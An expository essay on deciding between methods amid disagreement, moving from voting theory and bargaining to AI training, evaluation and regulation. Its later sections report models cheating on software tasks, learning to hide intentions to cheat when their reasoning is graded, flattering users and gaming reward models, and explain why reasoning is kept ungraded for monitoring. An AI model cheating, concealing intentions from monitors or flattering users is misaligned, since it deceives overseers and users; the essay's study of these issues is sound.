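Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can do all of this. Majority voting on pairs can produce a cycle, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The Borda count avoids cycles, but its ranking of two options can depend on other options, as when S reversed the order of P and Q.

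The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A group could also count how strongly people feel, but then it would again have to compare one person's units with another's.

Groups can also avoid cycles in majority voting if their members' rankings follow a pattern. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) explains a result Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose people can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then can't produce a cycle, and the favourite of the voter in the middle never loses to another option.

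The riverbank plans fit this pattern if councillors accept the scores and weigh them as before. From worst to best for wildlife, the plans are P, Q and S. A councillor prefers P to Q only if she gives wildlife little weight, and S to Q only if she gives it a lot, so nobody can rank Q last of the three. Even if councillors disagree sharply about wildlife, majority votes between pairs of these plans can't produce a cycle in which each plan loses to another.

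List thinks discussion is more likely to produce agreement about what the question is than about the answer. He and three colleagues tested this with deliberative polls, in which people answer questions, discuss the issue for a weekend and answer again. The Texan polls they examined were all about energy, and in every one people's rankings fitted a single line better after the discussion. In an Australian poll on the monarchy, the fit was at least as good as before. List also cites work suggesting that a consistent result is likely even if only 75% of voters, or fewer, share the line.

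Agreeing on a line can itself favour one side. If the council decides that the riverbank is a question about wildlife, it will not discuss paths, which puts people who care mainly about access at a disadvantage. List accepts that agreeing on which dimension matters is often the hardest step, because it is usually a question of values. A consistent vote shows only what the councillor in the middle prefers, which may not be the right choice.

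### Bargaining

A majority vote also doesn't reflect how much each side cares. If 60% of the council slightly prefers P and 40% strongly prefers Q, P wins. The wildlife party could try to win the other side's votes by supporting something they want more than P, such as a new bus depot. Both sides could gain from this trade without changing their minds about the river.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems. His solution is the possible agreement that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Suppose the council needs a two-thirds majority to build anything, so neither party can act alone.

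| | Gain to the flood party | Gain to the wildlife party | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Q | 8 | 12 | 96 |

Nash's rule selects Q. It doesn't require comparing the parties' units, because multiplying all of one party's numbers by ten would multiply both products by ten and leave Q ahead.

The result does depend on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the flood party's supporters could pay for their own wall, worth 8 to them and nothing to the wildlife party. Q then gives the flood party no gain, so Q's product of gains is 0, while P's is 2 × 2 = 4. If the parties have to pick one plan outright, Nash's rule now selects P. The flood party's better fallback changes the result, even though nobody has changed their mind about wildlife. Bargaining therefore tends to favour people who can do without an agreement, and it leaves out anyone who doesn't take part in the talks,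 such as future residents.

### Procedures that people accept whatever they yield

People often accept a decision they dislike because they think the procedure was fair. Two friends who can't agree on a film may toss a coin, and the loser has no complaint. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called cases like this pure procedural justice, because there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. He contrasted them with a criminal trial, where the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict.

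Someone who believes the town owes the otters a home won't think a vote can make P the right plan. She may accept the vote anyway, because she wants to go on living with her neighbours under rules they also obey, or because she expects to win other votes. These reasons can be strong, but they aren't always enough. Skitka's studies found that people with strong moral convictions may call an institution fair before it decides and then reject its decision.

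Choosing a procedure can reopen the dispute over ends. If 60% of councillors want P and 40% want Q, a majority vote selects P, a rule requiring unanimity leaves the riverbank as it is, and a lottery weighted by votes gives Q a 40% chance. Councillors who can foresee these results will tend to support whichever procedure favours their plan.

It helps to choose the procedure before anyone knows which decisions will come up. A councillor who expects to be in the majority on some issues and the minority on others has reason to want rules she could accept from either side. This works badly for a permanent minority. If the same 40% are always outvoted, they would win none of ten decisions under majority rule and about four under weighted lotteries, so they have good reason to reject majority rule even in advance.

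If people disagree about the procedure, they need a procedure for choosing it, and they may disagree about that too. The same difficulty arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, because she may also be unsure how to deal with her uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that she could be uncertain at any particular level without being uncertain at every level at once, since human beings can't form doubts about the hundredth level. They suggest that she go up only until she reaches a level where she has no doubt, and follow the answer there. Even the rule "deal with uncertainty however you like" applies to people who doubt it, so every approach has to stop at some level.

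A council can stop the regress in much the same way. It doesn't have to prove that majority voting is the best procedure before it votes, as long as its members accept the vote. Their reasons for accepting it can differ if nobody treats their agreement as evidence that the procedure is right. The regress is therefore not vicious in principle, because a group needs only one level at which enough people agree.

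Sometimes no such level exists. When people in a province want to secede, one side says that only the province should vote and the other says that the whole country should. They can't settle this by voting without first deciding who may vote. Carrying on as before isn't neutral, since it gives the unionists what they want for as long as the argument lasts.

### Trying a method before deciding

People who can't agree on a method may still agree to try one for a while. The losing side gives up less if it can reopen the question later, and both sides may learn from the trial. For about seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city, and then it held a referendum. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial. A narrow majority of the city's voters voted to keep the charge, although most residents had opposed it beforehand.

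Keeping options open can be worthwhile even for someone who is fairly sure of her view. Suppose the mayor is now 90% sure of the flood view. P's expected lead is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so she should choose P if the choice is final. But P's concrete walls would permanently destroy the riverbank, while Q's wetlands would still allow walls to be built later. Suppose she could adopt Q for a year and would reach the correct view by the end of it. If she then switched to P, the year without it and the work of switching would together subtract 0.5 points.

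If she builds P now, she has a 10% chance of losing 10 points compared with the right plan, an expected loss of 1. If she starts with Q, she has a 90% chance of losing 0.5, an expected loss of 0.45. Starting with Q is better, although she thinks P is probably right.

This advantage disappears if the year of delay loses more than about 1.1 points, as it could if the river floods. The advantage also depends on her learning something. A trial on one stretch of river can show how many otters return, but it will help her decide how much an otter is worth only if seeing the otters changes her mind, as Dewey thought such experience could.

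The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens when the trial ends. If a council needs a majority to change anything and is evenly split, the default will stand, whether that is to stop the trial or to continue it. The trial may also change who has an interest in the result. For example, people who have bought houses behind a temporary flood wall will vote to keep it.

Some people object to the trial itself. Suppose a parliament proposes to allow assisted dying for two years and then review the results. Supporters see this as a cautious experiment that a later parliament can stop, but opponents who think assisted dying is murder believe it would permit several hundred murders before the review. Parliament can repeal the law but can't bring back anyone who died under it. Waiting for more evidence is also irreversible for patients who spend those two years dying in pain. Each side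 can say that the other's cautious option does permanent harm, and they can't decide which harm is worse without settling the dispute that the trial was meant to postpone.

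## Judging ways of training AI systems

Developers of AI systems also choose between methods, and they often disagree about what the systems should do. A language model is a program that learns from a huge collection of writing which piece of text is likely to come next, then produces text one piece at a time. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward, takes the place of v in the formula for a method's value, so whoever defines the reward decides which results count as good.

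### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome-based reward depends only on the final result, while a process-based reward depends on each step towards it. Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes that 10% of 80 is 8, that 5% of 80 is 5, and that the answer is therefore 12. An outcome-based reward gives full marks because the answer is correct, but a process-based reward would mark the second step as wrong.

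*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The researchers trained one version of a language model by rewarding correct final answers and another by having it imitate complete human solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem. To choose one, the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. They counted the wrong final answers, and people checked a sample of the correctly answered problems for faulty steps.

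| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on human judgements of each step | 14.1% | 3.5% |

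Someone who only wants correct answers has little reason to pay for human solutions, each hundreds of words or symbols long, when bare answers work nearly as well, but a teacher who wants to show pupils the working does. The two can accept every figure in the table and still rank the methods differently. However, the figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if two raters have to agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

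The researchers were surprised that the reward model trained only on final answers matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. When they used such a reward model to train the version that had been given almost no human solutions, that version's rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

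Uesato and colleagues warned that this may not happen outside mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the answer. An assistant may well get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. The researchers recommended outcome-based reward where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based reward elsewhere. For example, engineers can reward a computer chip layout for using little power without knowing how to design a better one, but they would need that knowledge to judge each step of the design.

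They also thought judging steps had a safety advantage. If a company rewards an assistant for its users' total satisfaction over a year, the assistant may learn to shift their tastes towards things that are easier to provide. If users instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their tastes doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study at OpenAI, used harder problems and a version of GPT-4 as the base model. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A ten-step solution with a 95% probability for each step would score about 60%.

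The reward model trained with process-based supervision picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could have explained the gap between them. But process-based supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions.

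Lightman and colleagues judged both reward models only by whether the solutions they selected had correct final answers, and the model trained on feedback about each step did better. A consequentialist can therefore favour process-based reward without valuing good reasoning for its own sake. But the experiment only used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, so it didn't show what would happen if developers used them to train the model that writes the solutions.

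### What reasoning models changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* how it had trained a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting, without human examples of reasoning. That version's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried and abandoned process-based reward models, which judge each step of the reasoning. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step and to check whether one was right, and they warned that a model could learn to exploit such a reward model.

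Other researchers reported similar difficulties. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process-based reward models usually do badly on problems harder than those in the two collections used in the early experiments. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models can game a learned judge, so using a reward model to judge steps brings back a weakness that developers had removed by checking final answers with a program.

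The two kinds of reward have also become harder to tell apart. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that derive judgements of steps from final answers. Suppose a model has written three steps of a solution. Researchers let it finish from there 20 times, and 16 attempts reach the right answer. After the model adds a fourth step, only 2 of 20 attempts do. The researchers can infer that the fourth step was bad without reading it.

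Such a score applies to a step but still measures only how often the step leads to the right answer, so a false statement that happened to help would score well. Someone who wants sound reasoning for its own sake needs another kind of judgement, from a human reader or from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Neither is available for much of what models now do. If a model is arranging a conference or reorganising a company's files, people may not know whether an action was right until they see the result.

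### How to score a model that cheats

Testing models raises the same problem as training them, because someone has to decide whether a result counts if the model got it in the wrong way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

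METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
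| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest, though all three come from the same attempts. For a simpler example, suppose a model tries 100 tasks, solves 40 properly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if the tester discards the attempts with cheating, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success.

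METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits a company that wants to know how much work it can safely hand over to a model, because work that breaks the rules may be useless to it. But it can underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate ability, because passing a test by cheating doesn't show that the model can do what the test was meant to measure. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

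METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. By publishing all three figures, METR let readers see how much the scoring rule mattered, just as the two health officials could report lives saved and deception separately.

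A developer has to make the same choice during training, with more serious results. Training will make cheating more likely if the developer rewards cheating attempts as successes, whereas treating them as failures will discourage the cheating that the grader detects but may leave the rest. The developer can add a rule against cheating to the definition of success, but can enforce it through the reward only as well as the grader can recognise a breach.

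### When the raters disagree

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the reply they prefer from each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

The usual reward model gives each reply a single score, u, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply i to reply j is:

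P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

If two replies have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers reply i is 50%, and it rises as i's lead grows. This formula works well if raters have roughly the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes. But raters may disagree because they want different things, and the formula has no variable for the rater's identity.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) that training on raters' comparisons implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count. This method gives options points for their rank.

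Suppose a patient asks a model about a serious illness. Reply A gives the prognosis bluntly, B gives it gently, and C offers encouragement without a prognosis. Of the raters, 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, these are the shares that each reply wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
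| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted total equal its actual total, so a reply with a higher total gets a higher score, and B comes first. The fitted model predicts that a rater will prefer B to A about 58% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins 60 to 40.

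B may well be a sensible compromise, since no rater puts it last. But the result depends on whether raters saw C, and they were probably comparing whatever replies the model happened to write. Nobody chose the Borda count or considered its drawbacks, as a council could before a vote. Reinforcement learning then makes B more likely for every patient, including those who would have preferred A.

Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A reply that some people love and others hate would then look different from one that everyone finds acceptable. The developer would learn that people disagree, but would still have to decide which reply the model should give.

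### Giving different people different answers

Pluralistic alignment covers attempts to make AI systems reflect several sets of values instead of one average. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three versions, which it attributes to Sorensen and colleagues (2024). Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her elderly father into a nursing home. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a particular set of values, such as one that puts family duty first. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 30% of people favour the nursing home, the model favours it in about 30% of its answers.

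A steerable model could avoid the problem with the Borda count by giving blunt replies to people who want them and gentle replies to others, if the developer can find out what each person values and how strongly. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several language models rate how far the same texts supported or opposed particular values. The models disagreed about whether the text was for or against the value on 48% of the items, and on 29% when they ranked texts against each other instead. The researchers also steered models with profiles of people's values, which raised the accuracy of one model's predictions for religious groups from 44.5% to 57.4%. A developer who relied on such profiles would still often misjudge people.

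Vishwarupe and colleagues object that a model can represent every view across its users and still hide disagreement from each of them. If one user says that nursing homes are cruel and another says that home care ruins daughters' lives, an agreeable model may tell both that they are right, so neither hears a reason to reconsider. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to admit that its view is partial, point out where reasonable people disagree, and change its position only in response to reasons, not because the user is annoyed.

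One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on disputed moral questions and found that both tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for the change. The study was small, with 198 trials of one model and 100 of the other, and developers have since released newer models. The study's standard also requires someone to decide what counts as a principled reason, as the paper acknowledges.

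### The case for a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think that pluralistic alignment has its priorities wrong. They argue that developers should train every AI system to meet a minimum standard that no user's or society's preferences can override, and adapt it to different values only in ways that still meet that standard. The system should pursue competence, which they define as actually solving the user's problem, within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law.

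Kazeev and Phan argue that people want accurate and honest advice but reward flattery when they rate it. Some widespread preferences also do harm. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that adapted to this tolerance of bribery might help people pay bribes. They give similar evidence from richer countries, including a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get some public services. That figure is weaker support, since people can think bribery works and still object to it.

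Kazeev and Phan's proposal looks like the fixed lists that believers in constraints defend, but they also tell researchers to "optimize for outcomes, not approval". They explain why outcomes are not enough. Suppose patients finish a course of pills 60% of the time if a model describes the benefits accurately and 80% of the time if it exaggerates them. A model rewarded for patients' health will learn to exaggerate. The developer could reduce the reward for each lie, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh the penalty. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the model may do to help, so that no amount of benefit can justify a lie.

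A consequentialist could accept this limit too, because models make mistakes and patients need to be able to trust them. Kazeev and Phan also let outcomes influence how strictly developers apply the standard. They accept that users will abandon an assistant that refuses to write a sales pitch, so they allow a model to help with persuasion but not to invent a testimonial.

Critics may say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has a test outside people's preferences. One can check a claim's accuracy against the facts and a model's honesty against its own estimates. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can check whether a model meets the floor, but it doesn't show that honesty should take priority over kindness or loyalty when they conflict, which someone from another tradition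 might dispute.

The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. One of their examples of a harmful majority view is support for hitting children, which remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could give a parent in one of these places accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to do it. They might call the advice incompetent because the punishment harms children, but they also say they judge competence by the user's goal, and this parent may only want immediate obedience. They leave room for separate safety limits on lawful but harmful advice, but those limits would need their own justification.

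### Whether several objectives only postpone the choice

Developers could instead give a system several objectives without combining them into one score. The system would discard every option that another one dominates and keep the rest. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, accepts that this represents conflicting values better than a single number does, but argues that it only postpones the difficulty. To act, the system still has to pick one of the remaining options, whether by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a person. Spizzirri thinks that hidden weights bring back the common scale that Berlin rejected, that arbitrary choice abandons the attempt to follow human values, and that people can't decide every case.

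His example is a system that moderates an online forum and has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Suppose it handles 1,000 posts a day, and on 940 of them every weighting of these goals that members consider reasonable gives the same verdict. People then need to decide only the other 60. Postponing the choice between weightings leaves them with a manageable number of decisions and shows them which posts they disagree about.

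Choosing arbitrarily does not always mean abandoning human values, either. If the system has excluded the dominated options, it can choose between the rest for the same reason that Sen's donkey can eat from either haystack. This defence is weaker if the system faces the same choice a million times. Any pattern in its choices then amounts to a weighting of values, and the people disadvantaged by that weighting may reasonably ask who decided on it.

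A private assistant can often avoid the problem by asking its user which objective matters most. That works for the tone of a letter, but a forum's decision to remove a post affects the writer and all the readers. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people should therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. A system could pursue its objective perfectly and explain everything it does, yet still serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing these conflicts. Spizzirri wants something similar, since he mainly objects to specifications that nobody can revise once the system is in use.

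People who can't agree on what an AI system should aim for may still agree that some systems are unfit for any of the proposed aims. Libert and colleagues propose four tests that don't require a correct answer. A model's decision shouldn't change when the same situation is described in other words. As one danger grows, its decisions should move in only one direction. It shouldn't choose as if at random. And it should never choose an option when everyone affected prefers another that those in charge permit.

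The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers varied the wording and the size of the danger, and sometimes added information that made one choice clearly better. Each model went through 10,500 trials, and none passed all the tests in all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

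A model that passed the tests would not necessarily be good, because it could make the same terrible decision every time. The tests also depend on judging which differences matter morally, and people may disagree about some of them. But if a model shuts a valve when a leak is described one way and leaves it open when the same leak is described in other words, neither people who value caution nor people who value quick action can rely on it.

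### A ban on grading the model's reasoning

As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide the model's reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The graders can reward or penalise what the model does and what it tells the user, but not the chain of reasoning it writes first. Developers adopted this listed prohibition for a reason related to evidence.

People can read a model's reasoning to check whether it is doing something it shouldn't. If the reward depends on that reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, whatever it actually does. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the reasoning, because such training pressures a model to conceal its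 intentions.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals this in 80 of those 100. The developer then starts to penalise bad reasoning.

| | Misbehaviour that the reasoning reveals | Misbehaviour that stays hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders don't see the reasoning | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Graders penalise bad reasoning | 12 | 48 | 60 |

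Total misbehaviour has fallen from 100 cases to 60, but hidden cases have risen from 20 to 48. The developer sees a fall from 80 cases to 12, so it will think the improvement is much greater than it is. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour.

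The ban on grading the reasoning rests on outcomes. OpenAI's staff may read the reasoning, and METR commends the company for monitoring its models closely, so neither treats it as private. If researchers found a way to grade the reasoning without teaching models to conceal anything, the case for the ban would disappear. Even now, by the figures in the table, the ban is better only if a hidden case of misbehaviour does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one that the developer can see and correct. A developer worried about a catastrophe that nobody notices in time would put the ratio far higher, while someone who mainly wants fewer rude or careless replies might put it below that and so have reason to drop the ban.

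Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report of a breach in which graders had seen the reasoning of recent models during some of their training. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis of the evidence. OpenAI would have had less reason to measure these effects if it had thought the act wrong in itself.

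A harmless breach is weak evidence that the ban is unnecessary. The usual argument for rules, that people make mistakes, is especially strong here because the damage would affect the evidence developers use to look for it.

The ban also conflicts with some early hopes for process-based reward. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues called process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. That assumes the written steps show how the model reaches its answer, and Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that they may not. This matters less in a maths lesson, because the pupil needs correct steps whether or not the model used them. In monitoring, the steps are useful only as evidence of what the model is doing. A developer could therefore leave the model's reasoning ungraded and grade a separate explanation written for the pupil. But that explanation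 would be no better evidence of the model's intentions than any other graded reply.

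## Judging ways of deploying AI systems

Once a developer has trained an AI system, employers decide whether their staff should use it, legislators decide which uses to forbid, and the developer decides how soon to release a stronger one. Each decision is a choice of method, and the people affected often want different things from it.

### Coding tools at work

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. They save changes to their code in small batches called commits. When a set of changes is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can check the changes and merge them into the main version of the program. A release is a numbered version for people to use.

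Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with another who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers working at the same time would have been less reliable, because many in the comparison group may have been using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three about five to seven months after developers adopted them.

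| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counts commits would say that AI increased output by 180%, and one who counts releases would say 30%. Output changed much less among developers who adopted two ordinary programming tools, so the increases probably aren't just due to people trying new tools before a busy period.

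The public may have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen where the researchers could measure it. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether those apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

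Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. Suppose a tool multiplies output at one stage by A, and people do the same amount of work as before at the next stage. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what it receives from the stage before, and σ measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human work. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the amount of code would then increase output at the next stage by about 43%, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 59%. After all five later stages, the gain from doubling the code would raise releases by about 8%.

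The model is very simple and uses the same two numbers for every stage, so the 8% is only an illustration. But the model gives a manager who wants more releases a reason to find out where work piles up before buying a tool that writes code faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm where work piled up in review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's merged pull requests within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

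Some of that rise could have had other causes, so he and his colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among their coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The study's main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

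The result also depended on when output was measured. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI but had roughly doubled after nine months, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

Another company couldn't conclude from this that it should announce a target too. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but it grew as individual developers took up the tools. He and his colleagues did not try to separate the announcement's effect from everything else happening at the company, so they have much better evidence about using AI than about ordering people to use it.

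Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but this doesn't seem to have happened, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The larger problem was that the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did more of the checking. For every 1,000 pull requests before the announcement, these figures imply:

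| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,108 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 390 | 651 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 992 |

People now review more than twice as many changes, but there is also nine times as much code that nobody has read. An executive who wants more finished work and an engineer who worries about unread code can therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their view.

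The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no direct measure of defects or outages. Spending on one of the tools also rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Using AI therefore doesn't dominate working without it, and the company has to decide how much the extra output is worth.

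The executive and the engineer may disagree mainly about a prediction. If she expects unread code to cause failures, the company could randomly choose which routine changes a person reviews and count the failures in each group for a year. But if she thinks somebody should understand the software that customers rely on, even if it never fails, the count won't change her mind.

### What the EU bans outright

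The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that grow with the risk. Article 5 lists the banned practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work for reasons other than medicine or safety. A company may sell software that ranks job applicants if it manages the risks, keeps records and makes sure that people can oversee the system. The maker of a spam filter has almost no duties.

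The argument from error supports this division. Some hiring software may treat applicants more fairly than a tired manager does, so a ban on hiring software would lose benefits. It is much harder to think of a good use for an app that undresses strangers in photographs.

The EU added these "nudifier" apps to Article 5 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the law firm Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the additions prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

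The same package postponed many of the graded duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new deadline for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. Graded duties take longer to apply partly because companies need technical standards that define how careful they must be. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the new deadlines will apply whether or not those standards are ready.

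Enforcing the ban on nudifier apps doesn't require proof that a particular picture did any harm. The ban exempts pictures made with the woman's explicit consent, but if she didn't give it, the app's maker can't defend itself by showing that she never found out. In this respect the ban is on the practice itself. A consequentialist can still support it because it prevents harm. Such pictures humiliate people and help blackmailers, and they can spread long before a court could assess their effects.

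According to Paul, Weiss, the ban also covers a general image generator if intimate images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Deciding whether measures are reasonable requires a judgement. Suppose users try 100,000 times a month to make such images, and the provider's filter stops all but 100 attempts. A stricter filter would stop 90 of those 100, but it would also refuse 50,000 legitimate requests from artists and medical illustrators. A victims' charity and an artists' association could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the present filter is reasonable.

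Definitions cause similar disputes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if the change exposes no more of the body and doesn't alter the sexual activity shown. This sensibly excludes brightening a photograph. But suppose a man has an intimate picture that his former partner sent him, and he uses AI to change the background to her office. The new picture exposes nothing more, so the change seems to fall outside the definition, although it could humiliate her more than the original. Other laws may still protect her.

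EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises legislators for rushing the bans and bypassing the Act's own procedure for changing the list. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. People will judge these exports differently depending on whose interests they think count. If making these images wrongs the person shown, it wrongs a woman in Brazil as much as one in Belgium. Someone who thinks the EU should protect only people in Europe may find the exports easier to accept, though a company abroad could use an exported system to make pictures of Europeans.

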